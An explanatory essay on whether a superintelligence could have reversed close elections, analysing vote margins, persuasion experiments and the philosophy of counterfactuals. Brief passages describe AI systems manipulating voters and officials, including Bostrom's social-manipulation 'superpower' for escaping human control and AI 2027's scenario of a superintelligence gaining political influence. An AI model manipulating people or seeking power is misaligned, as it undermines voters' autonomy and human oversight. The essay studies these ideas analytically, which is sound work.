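# Could a superintelligence have changed the outcome of a national election?

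## The question and the background it needs

Whether a superintelligence could have changed the outcome of a national election is a thought experiment from debates about how powerful artificial intelligence might become. People take a real election that one candidate narrowly lost and ask whether that candidate would have won with the help of a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The answer depends partly on how many votes separated the candidates and on what influences votes, which political scientists study. The question is also epistemological, because nobody can rerun the election to check the answer.

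George W. Bush beat Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election because he carried Florida, where his official margin was 537 votes out of almost six million. If Gore's campaign had had a superintelligence from the summer onward, it could have read every poll and local newspaper, drafted the speeches, planned the candidate's days and talked at length with any willing voter. That could plausibly have made Gore president, but with so small a margin, so could one more competent field office. *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* (2024), an appeal to effective altruists for time and money, claims that many organisations have arguably flipped past presidential elections. If that is right, concluding that a superintelligence could have flipped Florida would teach us very little about superintelligence.

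Some people raise the question to show how much intelligence can do with words alone, since persuading voters can win control of a state without factories or weapons. Others raise it to show the limits of intelligence, because many voters aren't listening, opponents respond, and unforeseen events intervene. Elections also attract confident explanations, and a narrow loss invites a theory about the one thing that would have reversed it. People tend to over-learn from dramatic events, according to *Seven lessons I didn't learn from Election Day*, a blog post from the week after the 2024 vote.

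### Where the idea comes from

The closest thing to an origin for this question is a list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* describes social manipulation as winning support, encouraging the courses of action the AI wants, and escaping human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which in an election would include the rival campaign and every consultant and journalist in the country. An AI that met this standard for persuasion could still move few voters, if few voters are open to persuasion by anyone.

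The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related point in a review of the book, which the same guide quotes. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase, earlier in evolution, had brought no such power. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, but elephants don't control mice, and Davis asked whether a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to us.

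The electoral version took shape in 2023. In June of that year a political scientist and a legal scholar, writing in Fortune (2023), imagined a machine called Clogger whose only objective is to maximise its candidate's chance of winning. Social media platforms already used AI to hold people's attention, and Clogger would use it to change how they vote. The two scholars were warning of a future danger, whereas this report's question concerns a past election whose margin is known, but the machine is much the same. On 25 October Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which also predicted "some very strange outcomes". Fox News reported the following week that Altman did not say what those might be. If he was right,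 an AI short of superintelligence might be able to change an election's outcome. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about deliberate takeover. Accidental persuasion might well swing an election too, though in a direction nobody had chosen.

Scenario writers have since claimed less than the word "superpersuasion" suggests. AI 2027, a detailed forecast from April 2025, follows a superintelligence as it gains political influence, but says explicitly that it is not claiming the system could talk any human into anything. The system is very good at ordinary lobbying, and according to AI 2027 the plot would hold even if it were no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is a modest assumption, but the system has to persuade officials and executives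 who already consult it every day, whereas a presidential campaign has to reach millions of strangers.

The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an argument between two friends that comes closer to the election case. One held that there is mostly "an efficient market for power": people notice a new route to power, adapt and push back, much as an easy profit in a financial market disappears once traders notice it. Software does not react this way when somebody hacks it. The other friend pointed to Lenin and Bonaparte and answered that a superintelligence can do whatever a human has done. To the objection that such men were lucky, the essay answers that an AI could back many human proxies, drop the failures, and wait years for a crisis. This is a fair reply about power in general, but it does not apply to an election, where the AI has one candidate and the date is fixed.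 It is also disputed whether political skill of that order exists at all.

Alarm about AI and elections was also common well outside these circles. *Don't Panic Yet* checks predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" against the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could take part. Those predictions were about ordinary campaigns and governments using the tools available then, so whether they came true is only indirect evidence about what a far more capable system could do.

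### Terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how far they go. AI 2027 uses the term for a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) allow arbitrarily high cognitive ability and unlimited computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. They chose this extreme definition because any limit on such a system also limits everything less intelligent. For elections, the useful definition is the one given at the start, with the system still limited by physical law and the information it can get. The limit on information matters because a campaign knows its voters through polls, records and conversations, which are all incomplete. Heninger and Johnson also give two reasons why a task might leave little room to improve on human performance. It may be so easy that people already do it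 almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. If a superintelligence could do little better than people at winning elections, it will be for the second reason.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. It is vague until someone specifies what changes and what stays the same. Here, that includes when the superintelligence arrives and whether the other side has one too. "Could have changed the outcome" is also vague, because people use it for anything from a bare possibility to a plan that would almost always work.

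The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up, in votes or in percentage points. A vote switch is one voter moving from one leading candidate to the other, and it changes the margin by two because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Gore therefore needed 269 switches in Florida, or 538 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. A persuasion effect is the average change in attitude or vote that a message causes, measured against a group that did not get the message. The information environment is everything through which voters learn about politics, including news, social media feeds, search results, chatbots, other people and the campaigns' own messages.

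### The Electoral College

Most of the examples in this debate are American, and in the United States electors choose the president. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, the District of Columbia has three, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the statewide winner. Those two give some of theirs to the winner of each congressional district. In 2000 Gore won the national vote by more than half a million but lost the election, by 271 electors to 266, because Florida's 25 went to Bush.

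The national margin is therefore a poor guide to how close an American election was. The margin that matters is in the swing states, the few that either side might win and whose electors would have reversed the result. "The case for contributing to the 2024 election" puts that margin below 120,000 votes in 2000, 2004, 2016 and 2020, in a country where well over a hundred million people vote. People who argue that a small intervention would have changed the result start from margins like these.

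### Why experiments assign people at random

Measuring how much a message moves voters requires separating its effect from everything else that was happening. Suppose a campaign launches a chatbot in September and its candidate rises from 46% to 49% in the polls by October. The chatbot may have caused the rise, but so could a debate, bad news about the economy, or a poll sample that happened to include more of the candidate's supporters. Comparing voters who used the chatbot with those who did not doesn't solve the problem, because people who choose to talk to a candidate's chatbot probably liked the candidate already.

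Each voter has, in principle, two ratings of the candidate: Y₁ after talking to the chatbot and Y₀ without talking to it. The chatbot's effect on that voter is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both ratings. The unobserved rating is a counterfactual, like the election outcome in this report's question. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect, though not the effect on any one person. If a coin flip decides who talks to the chatbot, the two groups will differ only by chance in age, party, temper and every other trait, including those no researcher thought to measure. The difference between the groups' average ratings then estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀.

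The groups' average ratings can still differ by chance. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s in their ratings, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). For ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and 1,000 people per group, that is about 1.3 points, so a true effect of two points would be hard to distinguish from no effect. Researchers reduce this error by also asking for a rating before the conversation and adjusting for it. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

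Random assignment can be done outside a laboratory. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) asked readers to take one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random because people don't choose when they are born. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate design. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, were randomly assigned by software to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, because answering the same question twice with a chat in between can itself shift an answer. Compared with the control chat, elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points and AI by a further 4.6. This partly supports Altman's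 forecast, at least for typed conversations about policy.

Scientific American describes an experiment on candidate preferences in which David Rand, a professor at Cornell, and his colleagues had Americans talk with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Preferences moved by "a couple of percentage points" towards the AI's candidate. The 2,306 participants took part in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. In the same article, Rand says that political scientists tend to think opinions are very hard to change. Only people near the middle of such a scale are likely to switch candidates, so a shift of two points is not the same as 2% of the vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 12 still votes for Trump. An experiment like this also can't show whether AI changed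 the result of a particular election, because each election happens once and has no control group.

### Influence and fraud

So far the superintelligence has only planned, written and talked, all of which works through voters who make up their own minds, however skilful the persuasion. Fraud, tampering with the count and coercion are different because they alter the tally or take away the voter's choice. This distinction is not the same as the one between honest and dishonest campaigning, since much false campaign speech is legal in the United States.

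In *What is there to say?*, a blog post written just after the 2016 election, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned both kinds of interference. He wrote that Russia and WikiLeaks had hacked one side and not the other, and that without that hacking the result might have been different. He also wrote that somebody might have hacked the voting machines that keep no paper record, which he estimated about a third of voters still used, and that probably nobody would ever find out. The first case is hard to classify because stealing the material was a crime, but any effect on the result came through what voters read. In the second, the result would change without any voter changing their mind.

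The election question is about lawful influence. If the superintelligence were allowed to change the vote count, a yes would be much easier to reach and much less informative, because the problem would be one of computer security, and a person of ordinary skill with the right access might manage it. Bostrom lists hacking and social manipulation separately, and anyone who wants to learn about persuasion should also separate them. People arguing online often don't. Some use "superpersuasion" to include blackmail, bribery and even drugs, while others mean talk alone, and the two groups can disagree for a long time before noticing that they are using the word differently.

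### What the answer depends on

If we set fraud aside, the answer depends on how many votes were needed and how many a campaign could move. The margin and the electoral system determine the first number. The second is roughly the number of people the campaign reaches, multiplied by the net share of them who switch once the other side has replied. By this calculation, Florida looks easy to flip. Gore needed 269 Bush voters to switch to him. If his superintelligence had reached 100,000 voters and won a net 0.3% of them from Bush, a net 300 would have switched.

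Changing an election's outcome also depends on how much a campaign can predict early enough to act on it. In the summer of 2000, nobody knew that Florida would decide the presidency, let alone by 537 votes. Better forecasting can reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but not uncertainty that comes from real chance. In a comment on the forum post *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, one reader argued that uncertainty about elections is almost entirely the first kind. If so, a better forecaster could gain a lot, and AI systems are already becoming good forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from 2026, predicted that they would match the best humans within about six months, and a few leading human forecasters were no longer confident of beating them. But the same reader made an exception for very close elections, where real chance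 may be large, and gave 2000 as the example. The 2000 election, which needed the fewest votes to change, may therefore also have been among the hardest to plan for.

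## What "could have changed the outcome" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about the 2000 election and still disagree about whether a superintelligence could have made Gore president, because "could have" has at least four meanings, running roughly from weak to strong.

### Four readings

The weakest meaning is that some action open to the campaign would have led to a different winner. This is almost certainly true for Florida, where Gore needed so few voters to switch that some rally, letter or advertisement his campaign never tried would surely have been enough. But this claim has hardly anything to do with intelligence, because anyone could have chosen the right action by luck.

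A foresight claim adds that an agent with only the information available at the time could have picked out such an action for a reason. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023), a philosophical paper on what "can" means, describes a darts player, Mirabel, who sees left and right reversed without knowing it. She is an excellent shot, so she would hit the left side of the board if she aimed at the right. In one sense she can hit the left side, because aiming right would do it, but in another sense she can't, because she doesn't know to aim right. A campaign that would have won by moving its last rally from Tampa to Orlando is in Mirabel's position, unless something people knew at the time favoured Orlando.

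A probability claim is that the agent's presence would have raised the candidate's win probability from p to q. A win probability is the chance that a candidate wins, given what people know at a stated time. Both p and q depend on the expected margin and how uncertain it is. The claim can be true even if Gore would still have lost with the agent present. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 satisfies it, and so does a rise from 0.10 to 0.90, so the claim means little without both numbers.

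The strongest reading is that the agent would have brought the result about nearly every time. This is close to the "success view" of ability in Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, people are able to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. For an election, we might imagine 100 versions of the 2000 campaign that differ in weather, news and slips of the tongue, and require the agent to win 95 of them. The comparison with p still matters, because an agent advising a candidate who already had a 97% chance would pass this test by doing nothing.

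Suppose, using invented figures, that Gore's chance in June 2000 was 0.50 and that a superintelligence would have raised it to 0.65. "A superintelligence could have made Gore president" is then true as an existence claim and as a probability claim, but false as a reliability claim, because Gore would still lose 35 times in 100. As a foresight claim, it may be true or false, depending on whether the moves that looked best in June would have worked in the autumn. To show how powerful intelligence is, people usually need something close to the reliability claim, but a margin of 537 votes supports only the existence claim.

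### Which other 2000?

All four readings compare the real year with one that never happened. Stalnaker (1968) asked how anyone can confirm a statement about such a case when investigators can gather evidence only in the actual world. He explained what these statements mean by considering a possible world in which the "if" clause is true and which otherwise "differs minimally from the actual world" (quoted in Zucchi, *Language and logic*). A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. For example, if Kant had died in 1778, the *Critique of Pure Reason* would have remained unfinished, because in the world most like ours where he dies that year, nobody finishes it.

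David Lewis published a similar theory in 1973. In his version, several worlds can tie for closest, and a counterfactual is true only if the result holds in all of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). Ties matter in a close election. If Gore wins in some of the closest worlds and loses in others, "Gore would have won" and "Gore would have lost" are both false on Lewis's theory. Stalnaker would call both indeterminate. On a common but controversial view, "Gore might have won" is true whenever "Gore would have lost" is false. Someone who says Gore might have won and someone who denies that he would have won can then both be right.

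Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. In 1975 Kit Fine asked what would have happened if Richard Nixon had pressed a button that launched nuclear missiles. A world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than one with a nuclear war, so the theory seemed to imply that pressing the button would have been harmless. The same reasoning would make every election result inevitable, since a version of 2000 in which Bush still wins is more like the real 2000 than one in which he loses.

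Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what makes a possible world close to ours. The most important criterion is avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law, followed by matching actual history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance in how things turn out counts for little or nothing. This ranking answers the objection about Nixon's button, because stopping the missiles would take an extra small violation and would gain only a rough resemblance to our history.

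A superintelligence in 2000 is a harder case. The sudden appearance of a working machine decades ahead of its time at Gore's headquarters in June would arguably be a very large violation of natural law. Avoiding that violation means going back much further, to some small event that made computing advance faster. But the economy, the news media and the internet would then have developed differently, and Bush and Gore might never have run against each other. Lewis's ranking therefore leads away from the case people have in mind, which is the real campaign of 2000 with only a superintelligence added.

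The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a method that fits this case better. They represent a situation as a set of variables and equations that show which variables depend on which. To evaluate a counterfactual, they cut one variable's links to whatever normally determines it, set its value by hand, and recalculate only what depends on it. Here the variable would be "Gore's campaign has a superintelligence from 1 June". Everything before that date stays as it was, and nobody has to explain where the superintelligence came from. Most people probably do this informally when they discuss the question.

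It remains unclear whether the accidents of autumn 2000 should also stay as they were. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. Most people would say that you would have won if you had bet. They are keeping the result of the toss fixed, even though it was pure chance. If we treat the accidents of 2000 the same way, Gore starts 537 votes behind in Florida and the superintelligence only has to make up that difference. If we let chance play out again, he might start 20,000 votes behind or 20,000 ahead. The superintelligence looks much more powerful under the first approach, though its skill is the same under both.

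The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary statements about what would have happened are false, because there is nearly always some small chance that things would have gone differently. His example is the tiny quantum-mechanical chance that all the air would leave a room. Many philosophers resist this conclusion, but in an election the chance of a different result is not tiny. One remedy is to include the chance in the statement: if Gore had had a superintelligence, his chance of winning would have been q. This is the probability claim again, and it is easier to defend than saying he would have won.

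### Luck and ability

If a superintelligence had advised Gore and Gore had won, that alone would not show that the superintelligence had the ability to win elections. *Week 1*, a seminar handout (Mandelkern, 2024), reproduces passages from the 1970s in which the philosopher Anthony Kenny made the general point. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime and be unable to repeat it, because he doesn't have the ability. Kenny said that he guessed the spelling of "seize" each time and got it right half the time, which is not the same as being able to spell it. He allowed that a single success shows ability only when the task is too difficult to succeed at by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

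If a superintelligence helped a candidate win an even race, that would be weak evidence that it could change election outcomes, since a useless adviser's candidate would also win half the time. Electing a candidate who began with a 1% chance would be stronger evidence. A single failure would also prove little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably had the ability to make it.

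In another of Kenny's examples, he can pick a card from a pack that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, an agent that can disturb a very close race might determine who wins without being able to ensure that Gore does.

Mandelkern now disagrees with Kenny about flukes, although he had earlier accepted, with two co-authors, that ability requires control. He imagines a small girl, Susie, who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm. His answer is 0.1%, her chance of hitting it if she tries. It stays at 0.1% even if there is only a 50% chance that she will throw, although the chance that she actually hits the bullseye is then 0.05%. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, because everyone is sure that Susie has no control over where the dart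 lands. Mandelkern concludes that if she does hit the bullseye, she was able to do so on that throw, though it doesn't follow that she can hit bullseyes in general.

His evidence is his own intuitions and some informal polling, and other philosophers require control, or at least a good chance of success. But both sides agree that one lucky throw does not establish a general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a trained tennis player without a racquet and ball, who has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now. The question about 2000 is about a specific ability, to win one election from one starting position, while the conclusions people want to draw from it are usually about a general one. On Mandelkern's view, the chance that a superintelligence would have been able to make Gore president is q, the chance that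 it would have succeeded if it had tried.

### Necessity and sufficiency

People also argue about elections in which something did intervene. Scott Aaronson, for example, remarked that the 2016 result might have been different without the hacking. Evaluating that remark means imagining the election without an intervention that happened, and judging whether the winner, whom it helped, would have lost. The claim that a superintelligence would have reversed the 2000 result instead requires imagining an intervention that didn't happen, and judging whether Gore, who lost, would have won with it.

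In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) use a separate quantity for each question, based on definitions Pearl introduced in 1999. As in the chatbot experiment, let Y₁ be the outcome with the help and Y₀ the outcome without it.

- The probability of necessity is P(Y₀ = loss | help, win), the chance that a candidate who had help and won would have lost without it.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y₁ = win | no help, loss), the chance that a candidate who had no help and lost would have won with it.

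"Interference decided the election" is a claim of necessity, and "a superintelligence would have reversed it" is a claim of sufficiency. Neither follows from p and q alone, because nobody sees the same election both with and without the help, but two additional assumptions are enough to derive them.

Exogeneity means that whether a candidate gets help is unrelated to how the candidate would have done with or without it. Assigning help by coin flip would guarantee this. Real interference may well violate it, since a foreign government might prefer to help candidates who are already likely to win. In the thought experiment, it holds by stipulation because we give the machine to Gore.

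Tian and Pearl use invented data about a painkiller to show how much this can matter. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who take the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who don't. From the trial alone, someone might estimate the probability that the drug was necessary for a given user's death as 2/16, or 0.125. But among people who choose for themselves whether to take it, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Combining the two sets of figures shows that the terminally ill patients all avoided the drug, so every user who died would have lived without it, and the true probability is 1. An average effect from an experiment can be a very poor guide to a particular case if the people in that case chose their own treatment.

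The other assumption is monotonicity, which means that the help never turns a win into a loss. Suppose that p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, and picture 100 versions of the same election. The candidate wins 30 without help and 60 with it. By monotonicity, the 30 original wins are all among the 60, so the help rescues exactly 30 of the 70 losses, and the other 40 stay lost. Of the 60 wins with help, 30 needed it:

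necessity = (q − p)/q = 0.3/0.6 = 0.50

Of the 70 losses without help, the help would have rescued 30:

sufficiency = (q − p)/(1 − p) = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43

So even a system that doubled a candidate's chance of winning would probably not have reversed a given defeat. The defeat is evidence that the circumstances were bad for the candidate, and in some such circumstances the candidate would have lost even with the system's help. The probability of necessity has a parallel in law. Courts have often assigned responsibility for an injury when exposure more than doubled the risk, which is the point at which this probability passes one half.

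The two quantities can be very far apart, as some more invented cases show.

| Candidate | p | q | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Hopeless case | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Strong favourite | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

If a hopeless candidate wins with help, the help was probably necessary, but it would have turned very few of that candidate's defeats into wins. A favourite hardly needs help, but one who loses without it would probably have won with it. The claim that a superintelligence would have changed the result is therefore easiest to make about a narrow upset, where it is also one of the least impressive.

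Monotonicity is doubtful in elections. Voters may learn about the machine and resent it, or the candidate may start to sound scripted. The machine may move money from one state to another, and the candidate may lose the first state as a result. Any change to a campaign also alters which accidents happen. A candidate who follows a better schedule gives different interviews, and one of them may go badly enough to lose the candidate an election they would have won on the old schedule.

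Without monotonicity, the same p and q give only a range for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the help turns 10 of the 30 original wins into losses. To reach 60 wins, it must then turn 40 losses into wins, so necessity rises to 0.67 and sufficiency to 0.57. At the extreme, it turns all 30 original wins into losses and 60 losses into wins. Tian and Pearl's bounds for this example are 0.50 to 1.00 for necessity and 0.43 to 0.86 for sufficiency.

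A system that sometimes backfires gets higher figures because p and q are fixed here, so each win it spoils must be offset by another defeat it reverses. Suppose a machine with no skill rearranges the candidate's diary in a race that is always a coin toss, so p and q are both 0.5. If chance events under the new diary are independent of those under the old one, half of all defeats would have been victories. Sufficiency is then 0.5, which is higher than the 0.43 for the skilled machine in the first example. In a very close election, "it would probably have reversed the result" is therefore weak evidence of power unless we also know how often the same intervention would have ruined a win.

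Tian and Pearl also caution that these quantities are useful for predicting the effect of an action only if the background conditions stay constant between observing the case and acting on it. They think this assumption is reasonable for a patient's susceptibility to a drug but less so for an economy, where people keep reacting to outside shocks and to one another. An election campaign is more like the economy, because the opponent responds every day.

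### What a claim has to fix

Whether someone can do something depends on which facts we hold fixed. In a passage that Mandelkern quotes, Lewis says that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because he has the right larynx and nervous system. But he adds that we shouldn't take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he never learned the language. Adding facts can also reverse a counterfactual more than once. If Gore had had a superintelligence, he might well have won. If Bush had had one too, perhaps Gore would not have won. But if Bush's had arrived only the day before the vote, Gore might have won after all. Judging a claim about a past election requires at least the following details.

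- When does the superintelligence start? Two years before the vote it could help to choose the candidate and the platform, but in the last week it could do little except decide where to send people.
- What does it know? It might have only the polls and records of the time, or also what historians learned later. If it knows in June that Florida will decide the election by 537 votes, the hardest part of the problem has gone.
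- How much money can it spend? A system that first makes a billion dollars on the stock market and then buys advertisements would mostly be testing the power of money.
- Which channels can it use? The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, we could say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults. Similarly, a superintelligence in 2000 might have to work through television, post and telephone, or it might bring chatbots that no voter had yet seen.
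- How many copies run at once? A single adviser to the candidate is a different thing from 100,000 simultaneous conversations with voters.
- Do voters know about it? If they do, the machine may become the main issue of the campaign.
- Does the opponent have the same help?

A usable version of the question might suppose that on 1 June 2000 only Gore's campaign gets a superintelligence, which can hold 10,000 conversations at a time. It starts with only the information a well-connected adviser could have found by then, and receives more as the campaign goes on. It is limited to the campaign's real budget and the media of the day, and voters don't hear about it until after the election. Would Gore's chance of winning have risen from 0.5 to at least 0.9? If Bush's campaign gets an identical system the same day, Gore's chance might stay close to 0.5, however capable the two systems are.

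## Vote margins and the chance of a different winner

To raise Gore's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, a superintelligence would have had to move far more votes than the 537 by which he lost. A campaign can only estimate the margin in advance, so it needs enough extra votes to win even if the estimate is wrong.

### Margins in the final count

Hillary Clinton received almost 2.9 million more votes than Donald Trump in 2016 but lost the election. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017), Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, Pennsylvania by 44,292 and Wisconsin by 22,748, a total of 77,744. Clinton needed all three states, because Trump would still have had at least 270 pledged electors if she had won only two of them.

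Each voter who switched from Trump to Clinton would have changed the margin by two, so Clinton needed switches equal to just over half of Trump's lead in each state: 5,353 in Michigan, 22,147 in Pennsylvania and 11,375 in Wisconsin. These total 38,875, or 0.28% of the 13.9 million people who voted there. She would have needed twice as many people if they had instead been nonvoters or supporters of minor candidates. Minor candidates had enough supporters for this, since Jill Stein of the Green Party alone got more votes in each state than Trump's lead.

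Joe Biden beat Trump in 2020 by seven million votes, or 4.5 percentage points, but the margins in the deciding states were smaller than in 2016. *The 2020 Election by the Numbers* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2020) gives his leads as 10,457 votes in Arizona, 11,779 in Georgia and 20,682 in Wisconsin. These add up to 42,918, three fewer than the total the Council prints. The Arizona figure matches the official returns in *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 3, 2020* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2021).

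About 21,500 switched votes would have given Trump those three states, but only a tie in the Electoral College. Biden had 306 electors to Trump's 232, according to the National Archives' *2020 Electoral College Results*, and moving the three states' 37 electors would have left each with 269. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote per state delegation, and Republicans were about to control most delegations. To win without the House, Trump would also have needed the elector from Nebraska's second congressional district, where he lost by 22,091 votes.

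In 2024 Trump beat Kamala Harris by 120,266 votes in Pennsylvania, 80,103 in Michigan and 29,397 in Wisconsin, according to the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives. Harris would have won all three states, and exactly the 270 electors she needed, if just over half of each margin, about 114,900 votes in total, had switched from Trump to her.

The Senate elections held on the same day are a useful comparison, because the same voters were choosing between the same two parties. Democrats won in Michigan and Wisconsin. The Michigan winner received about 24,000 fewer votes than Harris did there, but her Republican opponent received about 123,000 fewer than Trump. In Pennsylvania the Democratic senator lost by only 15,115 votes. Different candidates could therefore shift the margin in a state by as much as Harris lost by. But with the Senate margins in all three states, she would still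 have lost Pennsylvania and the presidency.

A referendum with a single national count has no swing states. The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by 17,410,742 to 16,141,241, a margin of 1,269,501. Reversing the result would have required 634,751 people, or 1.9% of those who voted, to switch sides. That is about sixteen times as many switches as that year's American presidential election needed, though people remember both votes as close. In 1984, Ronald Reagan led by 18 points, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024), so nine in every 100 voters would have had to switch just to level the national vote.

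| Vote | Where the switches were needed | Margin | Switches needed | Share of voters there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2000 | Florida | 537 | 269 | 0.005% |
| US 2020 (for a tie) | Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin | 42,918 | 21,461 | 0.18% |
| US 2016 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 77,744 | 38,875 | 0.28% |
| US 2024 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 229,766 | 114,885 | 0.71% |
| UK referendum 2016 | Whole country | 1,269,501 | 634,751 | 1.9% |
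| US 1984 (to level the national vote) | Whole country | 18 points | about 8.4 million | 9% |

### Why hindsight makes the numbers small

The figure of 38,875 switches for 2016 is correct but misleading, because it applies only to someone who knew beforehand which three states would decide the election and by how much Clinton would lose each.

A campaign that didn't know which states would matter might have tried to move opinion by the same amount everywhere. Trump's largest percentage lead in the three states was 0.76 points, in Wisconsin, so 0.38% of voters in every state would have had to switch. Almost 137 million people voted, so that is about 520,000 switches, thirteen times the usual figure. For 2024, when Trump led by 1.7 points in Pennsylvania, the same calculation gives about 1.3 million switches instead of 115,000.

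These larger numbers still rest on the assumption that the campaign knew how far behind it would finish. One percentage point of Pennsylvania's vote in 2016 was almost 62,000 votes, which is more than Trump's lead there. If Clinton's polls there were wrong by one point, her campaign could not know from them whether she was winning. A campaign in that position has to aim for a lead big enough to survive a polling error and whatever happens in the remaining weeks.

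### The chance of winning before election day

A simple model shows how big that lead has to be. Suppose a forecaster expects the candidate to finish m percentage points ahead, with m negative if the candidate is behind. The standard deviation s measures how far the final margin typically falls from m. If the possible margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the final margin will be within s points of m about 68% of the time and within 2s points about 95% of the time.

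The candidate wins if the final margin is above zero, so the win probability is the share of the bell curve that lies above zero:

win probability = Φ(m/s)

The ratio m/s is the expected lead measured in standard deviations. Φ (phi) is a function, found in any spreadsheet, that turns this ratio into a probability. An expected tie gives Φ(0) = 0.5. A lead of one standard deviation gives 0.84, and a deficit of one gives 0.16.

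If a candidate is expected to lose by two points, with a standard deviation of three points, m/s is −2/3 and the chance of winning is Φ(−2/3), or about 0.25. If an adviser improves the expected margin by one point, the chance rises to Φ(−1/3), or 0.37. An improvement of four points turns the expected deficit into a two-point lead and raises the chance to 0.75. Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so a one-point improvement requires a net 0.5% of voters to switch, and a four-point improvement requires 2%.

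An odds ratio is another way to express the same change. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 0.25 chance is odds of about 1 to 3, and a 0.75 chance is odds of about 3 to 1. The odds ratio is the odds with the intervention divided by the odds without it, which is about 9 for the four-point improvement and about 1.7 for the one-point improvement.

Moving a candidate from a 1% chance to an even chance takes a much larger shift. With the same standard deviation, a candidate with a 1% chance is about seven points behind, because Φ(−7/3) is about 0.01. Reaching an even chance therefore requires a seven-point gain, or 3.5% of all voters switching. The four points that took the first candidate from 25% to 75% would take this one from 1% to only 16%. The odds ratio would be about 19, compared with 9 for the first candidate, although the adviser would have moved the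 same number of voters. Odds ratios therefore can't be used to compare advisers whose candidates started from different positions. The change in the expected margin is a better measure of an adviser's effect.

The result also depends heavily on s. The next table keeps the candidate two points behind and changes only the uncertainty.

| Standard deviation | No help | One point better | Four points better |
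|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 3 points | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 6 points | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

When uncertainty about the result is high, a trailing candidate has a fair chance of winning without help, and still has a large chance of losing after a four-point improvement. The same improvement almost settles the election when uncertainty is low. Uncertainty usually falls as election day approaches, but that also leaves less time to persuade voters.

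Three points is probably an optimistic value for a close state. *2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2021), a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found that in the last two weeks of the campaign, national polls missed the margin by an average of 4.5 points and state presidential polls by 5.1. The national error was the largest in 40 years. Averaging polls cancels some of this error but not the part they share, and in 2020 the national polls overstated Biden's lead by 3.9 points on average. A forecast made in June must also allow for events between June and November.

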